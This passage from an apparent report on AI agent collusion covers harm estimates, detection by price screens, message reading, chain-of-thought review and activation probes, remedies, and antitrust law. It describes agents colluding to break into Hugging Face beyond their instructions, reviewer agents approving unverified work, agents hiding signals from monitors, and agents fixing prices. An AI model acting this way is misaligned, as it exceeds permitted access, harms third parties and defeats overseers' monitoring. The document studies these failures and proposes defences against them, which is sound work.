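Victims may not complain because each loses so little. If a million customers each pay 5 pence too much every week, they lose £2.6 million a year between them, but only £2.60 each. An investigator can estimate the total from prices and sales without finding any victims. But the estimate is sensitive to the competitive price the investigator assumes. If the real competitive price is one penny higher, the total falls by a fifth.

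Some third parties never learn that anything happened. A seller shut out of a sealed auction sees only that it lost, and a principal sees only that a reviewer approved the work. If 13 of every 100 pieces of work are faulty and the reviewer catches a quarter of them, about 10 faulty pieces get through. The principal's loss is the cost of the faults that an honest reviewer would have caught, and the principal may not discover it until much later. The principal could estimate the loss earlier by having someone recheck a random sample of approved work.

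A fair account of the harm has to include the gains that collusion sometimes brings to outsiders. If the two sellers in the logit game sold a polluting fuel instead of coffee, their cartel would reduce sales by 213 units per 1,000 customers. Customers and sellers together would lose £159, so the cartel would raise total welfare if each unit did more than about 75 pence of damage to bystanders. The customers would still be £388 worse off. This hardly justifies cartels, because a pollution tax could achieve the same reduction and leave the extra money with the public.

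### What an account of the Hugging Face attack would need

An estimate of the harm done in July 2026 would have to combine very different costs.

| Who was affected | What to count |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Staff time, outside specialists, rebuilt machines, postponed work, lost business |
| Its users | Time spent replacing access tokens and checking accounts, misuse of exposed private data |
| Owners of other accounts and applications that the agents used | Clean-up, computing bills, interrupted service |
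| OpenAI, as the agents' principal | Damage to its research systems, a spoiled test, the loss of a model it had to stop using |
| Anyone who gained | Security flaws fixed before a worse attacker found them |

If the baseline is agents that obeyed their instructions, all the harm counts, because those agents would not have accessed Hugging Face. Measuring the harm from collusion in particular would require estimating what the same agents would have done without their message board. Some might have broken in alone, but they could not have shared access with hundreds of others.

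Small losses of time among users could add up to a large part of the total harm. If 100,000 people each spent ten minutes replacing tokens, that would be almost 16,700 hours of work, and hardly any of it would appear in a company's accounts. Other harms are easy to count twice. Replacing credentials reduces the risk of misuse, so an estimate that includes the replacement cost should count only the remaining risk. Some spending on new security may also have been needed anyway, in which case the attack only made it happen sooner.

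The harm from exposed private data is probably the hardest to price, because it may come years later or never. An estimate can only multiply the chance of misuse by its likely cost. A 1% chance of a £1 million loss would count as £10,000, although the owner of the data will lose either nothing or £1 million.

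## How collusion is detected

Someone who knows how much they lost still has to find out whether agents cooperated to cause the loss. Investigators can look for evidence in market outcomes (such as prices), the messages agents send, the reasoning they write down, and the activity inside their models.

False alarms are a problem for tests of collusion because collusion is probably rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 markets contain a cartel, and a test catches 80% of the cartels but flags 5% of the honest markets. It would flag 80 cartels and 495 honest markets, so about six in seven alarms would be false.

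Researchers often summarise a test by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

### Market outcomes

Competition authorities use price screens to look for cartels. These are statistical tests for suspicious patterns in prices or bids. The economists Harrington and Imhof describe three signs of possible collusion. A collusive marker is a pattern that fits collusion better than competition, such as prices that stay flat while costs change. A structural break is an abrupt change in the data, which could mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. An anomaly is a pattern that competition cannot explain.

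High prices alone do not prove coordination, partly because outsiders rarely know the sellers' costs. In the logit game, two sellers both charging 1.80 have a collusion index of about 0.91 if a unit costs them 1.00. If a unit costs them 1.38, then 1.80 is the competitive price. Prices can also be high because agents copy one another out of habit or misjudge demand. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that collusive and competitive price patterns can look very similar, especially in changing markets.

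A screen also cannot distinguish explicit from tacit collusion or prove a cartel by itself (OECD, 2013). Authorities mostly use screens to decide which cases to open or prioritise, according to *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (Pachnou and Westrik, 2022).

A false alarm can lead an authority to spend time and money investigating firms that broke no law, and those firms presumably have to pay for lawyers. The cost would be higher if a screen could justify a dawn raid, an unannounced search of a firm's offices, as Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2025) propose in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*. They recommend using several screens together. Suppose two screens each flag 5% of honest markets and 80% of cartels, and their mistakes are independent. Acting only when both flag a market reduces false alarms to 0.25% of honest markets, but it also reduces the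 share of cartels caught to 64%.

Normal prices do not rule out collusion either. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that bidding agents can cost a seller money even when each agent's bids look competitive on their own. An investigator would have to compare the bidders with one another, but honest bidders' prices also move together. In 24 days of auctions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, a screen set to flag 5% of presumably honest pairs had to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the data were cleaned. More data would not lower this threshold, because the similarity between honest bidders is real. In a simulated auction, the bids of two agents running the same language model had a correlation of only about 0.05.

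*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops an audit, first proposed by Hartline and colleagues, that uses a seller's own data to test whether it could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. In the logit game, two sellers at the monopoly price of 1.925 each earn 0.3375 a round. Both would fail the audit, because either could have earned 0.4117 by charging 1.662 while the other stayed at 1.925. A seller that is merely bad at setting prices could also fail, so failing does not prove collusion.

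Past prices don't show how a program would have responded to a price cut that never happened, so an authority can learn more if it can also test the pricing software. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) assume that an auditor can find out what two programs with fixed rules would charge after every possible pair of prices. After a price cut, competitive programs tend to return to their usual prices immediately, while colluding programs often go through a period of low prices first, which punishes the program that made the cut.

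The researchers measured these detours in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. Three of their measures had correlations with the collusion index of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value, and none needed data on costs or demand. But the method misses grim trigger strategies, which look competitive because they never return to high prices. It would also be hard to apply to language models because their next price can depend on pages of notes, so nobody could list every possible situation.

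### Messages

Agents' messages can reveal an agreement and show who took part, as when Anthropic's pricing agents wrote to one another about price floors. They reveal nothing about tacit collusion, and a reader can overlook explicit collusion too. In *Colosseum*, pairs of agents sometimes gained at their teammates' expense while a model that read their messages found little sign of collusion. Agents can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, in some cases so well that no reader could find it.

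Rose and colleagues tested how well language models could spot the card counters in their blackjack experiment by reading the table talk. Each model read 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

| Model and what it knew | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, told to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
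| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also given examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

Claude made no mistakes when it had examples of the same scheme, but an operator often won't know what kind of collusion to expect.

Sometimes the agents' messages contain too little evidence for any reader to detect collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push the group towards the worse of two options. In 57% of 1,000 attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. A classifier that knew which option each member had supported in each round caught only 5% of the attempts when allowed false alarms in 1% of the other discussions. The silent attempts did less damage, though, since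 they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

Wrongly flagging messages between agents as collusion can interrupt useful work. Two agents that privately divide up tasks may only be trying to avoid doing the same task twice, and an operator that blocks them makes the team less efficient.

### Written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can reveal motives that don't appear in its messages. Investigators learned most of what they know about why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face this way. But a chain of thought may be incomplete or misleading, and even an accurate one may not reveal collusion.

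*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this with nine models in the logit game. Two or three agents running the same model competed for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own last price, its competitors' last prices and its total profit, and had to reason step by step before setting a new price. Some agents also read a reminder that a lower price may attract customers.

In the two-seller markets, Lee and Park measured the accuracy of the agents' reasoning in two ways. Structural faithfulness compares the causes and effects an agent describes, such as a competitor's price affecting its own sales, with statistical relationships in the market data. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The intent gap compares how often the agent's reasoning sounds competitive, cooperative or neutral with how often it priced below, above or close to its competitor's previous price. A gap of 0 means the two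 match.

| Model, two sellers | Collusion index as reported | Collusion index recalculated | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The reported collusion index is too high because it uses the wrong benchmark profits. Lee and Park give the correct competitive and monopoly prices, but pair them with profits of 0.183 and 0.316 instead of the correct 0.2229 and 0.3375. On their scale, two perfectly competitive sellers would score about 0.30 instead of 0. Correcting the benchmarks makes the collusion look much weaker but doesn't change the ranking of the models. With three sellers, where the benchmarks are nearly right, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.36, GPT-5 0.27 and Haiku 4.5 0.19.

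Across the nine models, structural faithfulness was not clearly related to collusion. GPT-5 described the market most accurately and still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that a model's reasoning can be accurate without revealing collusion, so nobody should rely on it as the only safeguard.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the paper's full title makes the stronger claim that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park concede that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone, and they never tested whether a reader could tell collusive runs from competitive ones. The intent gap is also a crude measure, since two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral.

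Agents may also write very little about what they are doing. Rose and colleagues ran the game in which two agents review each other's work but cannot send the complete log. They counted 229 of 480 episodes in which at least one agent colluded. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' explanations and private notes and found that the collusion was stated in only 2 of the 229. The researchers are not sure whether agents in the other 227 episodes colluded deliberately or just used poor judgement.

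Another result from the same game suggests the evidence can be easier to find. Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 on episodes that Shi and colleagues published, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages. The figure of 2 in 229 therefore probably depends a good deal on which texts the reader sees and what counts as an admission.

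A false alarm is likely when an agent writes in its reasoning about avoiding a price war but then prices competitively. If a developer trained its model not to write such sentences, the model might stop writing them without changing its prices, and its reasoning would become less useful as evidence of collusion.

### Activity inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from examples which patterns in these numbers go with collusion. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions from NARCBench, their set of tests for collusion detectors. In these discussions, two of the four agents had secret instructions to steer the vote.

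The probe gives each agent a suspicion score, but the operator does not know which agents might be colluding, or how many. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form more than a million. Rose and colleagues' framework, HELIOS, therefore combines the scores of all the agents into one number. One rule takes the highest score, and another takes the average of the top two scores minus the average of the rest. Under the second rule, scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 2.6.

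The best rule for combining an agent's scores over time depends on how the agents collude. If an agent colludes rarely but gives a strong signal when it does, taking the highest score works better, since an average would hide the signal. Averaging works better for an agent that colludes constantly but gives only a weak signal, because random noise cancels out while the signal remains. The operator has to choose a rule without knowing which kind of collusion to expect.

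Repeated checks also increase the risk of a false alarm. HELIOS includes a method that works like a series of bets against the agents' honesty. The operator starts with an imaginary £1, and if the agents are honest, the bets make no profit on average. The money then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the operator raises the alarm only at £100, it can check as often as it likes and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 1%. Rose and colleagues left large-scale tests of this method for future work.

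The probes worked very well on blackjack, which they had not been trained on. The best rule for each of the four models tested had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Blackjack was the hardest task for models that read messages, but the probes did worse on six other kinds of task, such as code review and news reporting, where the best rule for each model had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers identified the best rule after seeing the results. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC on blackjack ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 depending on the rule. On the six harder tasks, the best rule caught 38% of collusive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 groups colluded, this test would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag 99 honest groups. The 38% is also uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs.

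The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In the review game, the best of five rules had an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues also built a test modelled on the July message board, but only 4 agents posted a solution in 1,152 runs, too few to tell us much about how well the probes work.

Mohsin and Rahman suggest that this weakness arises because the probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. They gave some agents the same secret instruction and had them refuse it. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another probe, trained with examples of refusal, distinguished them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text. The card counters in blackjack also had secret instructions that the honest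 players lacked, so the near-perfect result there may also come from detecting the instructions.

An agent's activations seem to contain some information about its decision whether to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected only 45% of collusion attempts, even after the researchers added more honest examples to its training data.

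A false alarm from a probe could lead an operator to shut down an agent that had refused to collude. A probe that detects instructions to collude can still be useful when the operator cannot see them, for example after an intruder has inserted one into an agent's input.

### Who can see the evidence

Only someone with access to a model's internals can use a probe. Rose and colleagues list three groups with this access: firms that run models with publicly available weights, developers that monitor their own models, and outside evaluators to whom a developer gives access before release. The table shows what each party can usually see.

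| Party | Market outcomes | Messages | Written reasoning | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside victim | Its own losses and public prices | No | No | No |
| Online marketplace | Yes | Those sent through its site | No | No |
| Firm that rents a model | Its own sales and public prices | Its own agents' | Sometimes only a summary | No |
| Firm that runs a model with public weights | Its own sales and public prices | Its own agents' | Yes | Yes |
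| Developer of a closed model | Rarely | Those its model writes or reads | Yes | Yes |
| Competition authority | Yes | If it can demand them | If it can demand it | Only with the help of whoever runs the model |

Even a developer may be able to monitor only one of the colluding agents. If two shops use agents from different companies, neither company can compute a suspicion score for both. To combine the scores, the companies would have to share data about their customers' agents.

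An outside victim may not know whom to ask. Hugging Face had detailed records of the July attack but could not tell from them whose agents were responsible. A customer who pays a few pence too much has far less information and depends on an authority, or on a company that may have little reason to look for evidence against itself.

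## Ways to prevent collusion among agents

Victims often can't tell that agents have colluded, so it is better to prevent collusion than to look for it afterwards. People can try to prevent it by changing the agents' instructions, the market's rules and payoffs, or the conditions the agents work in.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from high prices that arise because agents misread their market. The four Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00, for example, would have earned more by cutting their prices, so showing them this might have been enough. The same advice would do little in a cartel that punishes price cuts, because its members keep prices high to avoid punishment.

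### Telling agents not to collude

Garra tested three remedies in the logit game, with two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1. The agents received one of two sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues wrote for GPT-4, either with or without the reminder that undercutting usually increases sales.

The first remedy was to warn the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to intervention or penalties. This was a bluff, since nothing happened to agents that kept prices high. The second was a real but undisclosed penalty that reduced the profits the agents saw when prices stayed above the competitive level. The third was a new competitor that charged a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each round.

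The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds, with seven runs for each combination.

| Remedy | Agents without the reminder | Agents with the reminder | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Random competitor | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 |

Among agents without the reminder, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by more than half, and the penalty cut it by about 86%. Garra's version of the collusion index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell from 0.57 to 0.24 with the warning and to 0.08 with the penalty. But six of the seven runs with the warning ended above the competitive price.

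Agents with the reminder already charged less than the competitive price, and the warning seems to have raised their prices slightly, though this may be chance. Garra describes the effects as exploratory, and the reported statistical tests compare the two sets of instructions with each other rather than comparing each remedy with no remedy.

Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But sellers write their own agents' instructions, and they profit from high prices. A seller may not know that its instructions encourage collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically tuning the agents' instructions can lead to stable tacit collusion, and that the resulting strategies also work in new markets. These strategies are in plain language, so an inspector with access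 could read them.

### Penalties and new competitors

The hidden penalty draws on Joseph Harrington's model of cartels. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price on which a cartel eventually settles, but damages that grow with the overcharge do lower it. Garra therefore used

penalty = chance of detection × accumulated damages

The chance of detection starts at 2% and rises if prices stay well above the competitive level for 25 rounds. Every overcharge adds to the damages, which shrink by 10% each round.

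These values make a full cartel unprofitable, but not a moderate one. With 100 customers, a seller earns about 22.3 a round under competition. If both sellers stayed at the monopoly price, each would earn 33.7 before the penalty but only 17.4 after it. At a shared price of about 1.65, however, each would keep about 26.9. The agents priced well below 1.65, but more capable agents might find this more profitable price.

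The agents' plans contained no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty. They presumably just learned that lower prices earned more. An unexplained penalty had much less effect in the review game. Pricing agents may respond better because they try different prices and can compare the results, while a reviewing agent that always approves never finds out what it would earn by rejecting.

The random competitor had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily create a new shop. As Garra acknowledges, the newcomer may have disrupted the pair's coordination, but it also took some of their customers, and the result combines both effects. Prices below the competitive level may not be a good target, since they could drive sellers out of the market.

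The newcomer's strategy also affects whether collusion continues. According to Cahyono's survey of earlier work, a single participant with a no-regret strategy can break up algorithmic collusion. But in the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a no-regret seller charged high prices when its competitor picked prices at random from a wide range.

### Enforced rules in a Cournot market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with enforced sanctions in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the price falls as total output rises. For example, each fishing crew decides how much to land, and the price at the harbour depends on the total catch.

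The experiment is based on a study by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms both make two products. One firm can make the first product for $40 and the second for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. With the values from that study, the price of each product is

P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the total output of that product. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units, sells them for $70 and earns $1,800. The firms can divide the market in this way without exchanging a message.

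Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices.

The third used a governance graph, a public document that lists the states a firm can be in, the violations that move it from one state to another, and the sanctions that follow. A firm starts in good standing and receives a warning if its output suggests collusion. If it continues, it pays a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is to suspend the firm from the market for a few rounds. A firm can regain good standing by spreading its production over both products again. A simple program with fixed thresholds applies the rules, and both firms read their current status every round.

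A sanction deters a profit-seeking firm if

p × S ≥ gain from collusion

where p is the probability of the sanction and S is its cost. In the example above, dividing the market gains each firm $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 costs $630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. A 75% fine needs a probability of only 26%.

The researchers tested each set of rules in 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product.

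| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The sanctions lowered the average grade for all six pairs of models. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, so the effect did not come from the threat of sanctions alone.

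It is less clear whether customers benefited. The grade measures the same patterns that the sanctions punish, and it ignores total output. If each firm made 27.5 units of each product, the grade would be 0. Yet the price would be $72.50, even higher than when the firms divide the market, and each firm would earn about $1,512, still more than under competition. The program also checks for firms whose output stays too similar, so it might detect this, but the reported grades would not show it. The firms' total profits fell by 16% under the sanctions, but fines contributed to that fall.

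Firms under the governance graph also received more guidance than those with the written ban. They received notices with repeated advice to diversify and updates on how close they were to regaining good standing. Some of the improvement may come from this guidance, and a test with the same notices but no fines could measure how much.

### Why the results on instructions differ

Garra's warning removed much of the excess price, while the ban in the Cournot market barely changed the average grade. Differences between models could explain much of this gap. In the Cournot market, the ban lowered Grok-4 Fast's average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Garra tested only DeepSeek-V3.1, which may happen to respond well to the warning. The rule against sharing answers in the quiz had similarly uneven effects.

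A ban on specialisation is also harder to follow than a warning about high prices, because even competing firms make more of the product that costs them less to make. A pricing agent can respond to the warning by lowering a single number. The ban did not specify how much specialisation was too much, and it included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit.

The warning still had an effect in the last 50 of 300 rounds, so it is unlikely to have worked only because agents had not yet learned that it was a bluff. But in both studies, real consequences reduced collusion more than words alone. A written rule takes little effort to add and is worth including, but an operator should test it on the exact model and task before relying on it.

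### What human remedies require of an agent

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides the remedies used against human cartels into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents. Each works only under certain conditions.

| Remedy | Human example | Version for agents | What has to be true of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
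| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion from a marketplace | The loss affects its choices, and it keeps its identity |
| Leniency | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | A reward for the first agent to report | It can recognise and prove collusion, and gains more by reporting |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Activity logs, monitoring agents, random audits | It leaves evidence and cannot predict the checks |
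| Market design | Shipping companies had to stop announcing planned price rises | Sealed bids, delayed data, changing partners | It needs the information or contact that the design removes |
| Governance | Independent observers attend the evaluation of bids | Documentation, gradual release, an off switch | It behaves in use as it did in tests, and people can stop it |

A fine paid by the owner affects an agent only if the owner changes the agent or the loss shows up in the agent's results. Even then, the fine can deter the agent only if it has something to lose. Some agents in the July incident believed that they had already failed their task, so a lower score would hardly have deterred them. Cahyono notes that earlier work mostly tested remedies while collusion was forming. In his own experiment, penalties often failed to break up pairs that were already colluding.

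An owner can also restart a penalised agent under a new name or change it slightly. Idowu and colleagues see no agreed way to decide when a modified agent counts as a new one. A marketplace could avoid this problem by attaching the penalty to the owner's account, if the owner can't easily open another.

### Rewards for agents that report

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a leniency scheme for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. If an agent reports a group of n colluders that it belongs to, its reward is

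(n − 1) × deposit

and the others lose their deposits. The agent must report before any damage occurs, so it can't profit from the collusion first and collect the reward later. It also puts down a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false. Encryption hides its identity to prevent retaliation.

In the simulation, each deposit was 1,000 and a completed task paid 100, so an agent that reported its only partner would gain as much as it earned from ten tasks. If the two expected a longer and more profitable partnership, both might stay silent. Larger groups make both honest reports and false accusations more tempting. An agent that accuses four others stands to gain 4,000 and risks 1,000, so false reports are profitable on average if the system's manager accepts more than one in five of them.

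When two of the ten simulated agents blocked the others' way, the share of tasks completed within the time limit fell from 70.5% to 62.3%. It returned to 70.5% when one of the two reported the other. But the researchers decided in advance that one agent would report, so the simulation does not show whether LLM agents would choose to do so. In the July incident, no agent alerted a human, though nobody had offered a reward for doing so.

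Collusion among copies of one model may be especially hard to break up with leniency schemes. Among humans, these schemes depend on each member's fear that another will confess first. Copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so perhaps all of them would report or none would. An agent that matches its competitors' prices out of habit may also not recognise that it has anything to report.

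Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that does not require anyone to report collusion. A marketplace promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price for lost income, but only if the other sellers punish it with price cuts of their own. If the sellers believe the promise, each has a reason to cut its price first, and the marketplace never has to pay. This could work against a cartel held together by threats, and perhaps against agents that keep prices high because they fear a price war nobody has threatened. It would not lower prices that are high because sellers misjudge demand.

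### Changing the agents' circumstances

Some remedies make collusion harder without requiring anything of the agents. One is to have competing firms use different models, but the pricing experiments and the Cournot market gave little reason to rely on this.

Limiting what sellers know about one another has better support. Keppo and colleagues extend the grim trigger calculation to a seller that notices only some of its competitor's price cuts. If it notices a cut with probability ρ, collusion can last when

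δ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / [(π_D − π_M) + ρ(π_M − π_N)]

With the standard values of the logit game, sellers can sustain collusion if their discount factor is at least 0.39 when they notice every price cut, or at least 0.56 when they notice half. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, they need to notice only about one cut in 30. In theory, then, partly limiting sellers' data would do little to stop patient sellers from colluding.

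Language models seem to be sensitive to how much price history they can see, since hiding past prices from one of two agents removed most of the excess over the competitive price. But shoppers need public prices to find the best offer. A marketplace could keep showing prices to shoppers and give sellers only delayed averages, though sellers could then collect the public prices themselves.

Making sure that agents can do a shared task within the rules helps prevent collusion. In the review game, colluders largely stopped once they could send complete logs. Developers could also remove impossible tasks like those in the July incident, accept "this cannot be done" as a correct answer and give agents a human to contact when they are stuck. These measures would not stop a price cartel, whose members can do their job within the rules but earn more by colluding.

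### The cost to useful cooperation

Measures against collusion can also prevent useful cooperation. In the review game, limiting agents' memory of past episodes reduces collusion. But Luo and colleagues point out that this memory also makes agents useful in long projects.

In one version of Liu and colleagues' simulation, stopping collusion slightly reduced the share of tasks the group completed. The colluders gave way to one another in choosing tasks and restricted what was left for the other agents. The whole group then completed 71.7% to 73.5% of its tasks, compared with 70.5% without collusion. When an agent reported the scheme, the penalties made the division of work fairer, but completion fell back to 70.5%. An operator that cared only about completed tasks would therefore have been better off leaving the colluders alone.

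Bans on communication can have much greater downsides because they also block honest conversations. If 1% of private conversations between agents are collusive, banning all private conversations is worthwhile only when the average collusive one does more than 99 times as much harm as the average honest one does good.

A marketplace can block messages between rival shops' pricing agents without losing much, because those agents have few legitimate reasons to communicate. Agents that build software together need to communicate constantly, so their operator would do better to check the finished work.

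Operators can also limit the harm from mistakes by starting with mild sanctions. The first step in the governance graph is a warning, which costs a firm nothing. The program also blocked 244 suspensions because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. But false alarms can still lead to fines, because the program checks for firms that change their output in the same direction at the same time, which two honest competitors might do when their costs rise.

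Another option is to train agents to recognise when cooperation is justified. Luo and colleagues did this for the review game with the following rewards.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The complete log arrived and the verdict is right | +1 |
| The complete log arrived and the verdict is wrong | −1 |
| No complete log, and the agent rejects the work | 0 |
| No complete log, and the agent accepts the work | −1 |

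An agent without a log always does better by rejecting the work than by accepting it, however reliable the other agent is. But it earns the most by getting the log and judging the work correctly, so it has no reason to reject everything.

The training that nearly eliminated collusion in Qwen3.6-27B did little or no damage to its useful work. Once a complete log had arrived, the model accepted the work 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% before training. It solved 86.5% of its own tasks, compared with 87.0% before. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted unverified work in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with the same kind of partner.

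These results depended on also rewarding the agents for solving their own tasks. In a shorter test without that reward, the success rate was 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the untrained model. Training against collusion can therefore make agents worse at their work if developers reward them only for not colluding.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in only one environment. The method also needs a clear rule about what evidence a decision requires and a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence has arrived. A software team could require certain tests to pass before agents approve code. Training pricing agents this way would be much harder, because no document an agent could request would prove that a price is competitive.

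## Who is responsible in law

A customer who pays a cartel's price usually knows who the sellers are but has to prove that they had an agreement. If agents attack a company's servers, the company can easily prove that someone wronged it but may not know whom to sue.

### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. High prices alone do not violate it, and the US Supreme Court has called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". A plaintiff who can show only that rivals' prices moved together needs further evidence, such as secret meetings or a price rise that would have made no sense for a seller acting alone.

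EU law goes slightly further, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. A single exchange of planned prices can qualify as one. But a firm may adapt to what it sees its rivals do, and parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. UK law uses the same two concepts.

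The petrol station owners who only read each other's signs therefore break neither law, and the same is probably true of two shops whose agents keep prices high by watching each other.

Lawyers argued about this gap long before software set prices. Donald Turner wrote in 1962 that courts could not sensibly ban tacit collusion, because they would have to order firms to ignore their rivals. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a high price can work as an offer, which rivals accept by matching it. Turner's objection is weaker for software. A judge can't make a manager forget a competitor's price, but can order a firm to remove it from a program's inputs. That order would also make the firm slower to match a competitor's discount, though.

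British authorities can also change how a market works without finding that anyone broke the law. In 2014 the Competition Commission, since replaced by the Competition and Markets Authority, concluded that cement producers were coordinating and ordered one of them to sell a plant. A similar order could limit the data that pricing agents receive, though it would not compensate customers for past overcharges.

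### Human cartels and agents acting alone

*Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) starts from four scenarios that the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described in 2015. In the Messenger scenario, people agree on prices and software carries out the agreement. In Hub and Spoke, competing firms use a common algorithm. In the Predictable Agent, firms' programs react so predictably that tacit collusion becomes easier. In the Digital Eye, programs learn on their own that collusion is profitable.

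Responsibility is easiest to assign in the Messenger case, where people agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority fined the online seller Trod £163,371 for agreeing with a rival, GB eye, not to undercut each other's prices for posters on Amazon. Software changed the prices to keep to the agreement. GB eye paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

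When agents act on their own, it matters whether they exchange messages. Suppose two shop owners tell their agents only to maximise profit, and the agents email each other and settle on a minimum price, as some did in the simulated vending business. If two sales managers had written those emails, both shops would normally be liable. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, just as an employee is, so the firm can't avoid liability by blaming it. This seems right, because otherwise a firm could fix prices legally by delegating the job to software.

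American courts could reach the same result, but they usually describe an agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Owners who never saw the emails made no such commitment themselves. Criminal charges would be even harder to bring, because prosecutors have to prove intent. An agent's proposal could cause legal trouble even if the other agent refused it, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an invitation to fix prices as an unfair method of competition.

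| How prices come to be high | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| People agree and software carries it out | Illegal | Illegal |
| Firms share a pricing system | Depends on what they agreed and what data they pooled | Depends on what they knew and whether they went along |
| Agents agree in messages without being asked to | Probably illegal, if courts attribute the messages to the owners | Probably illegal |
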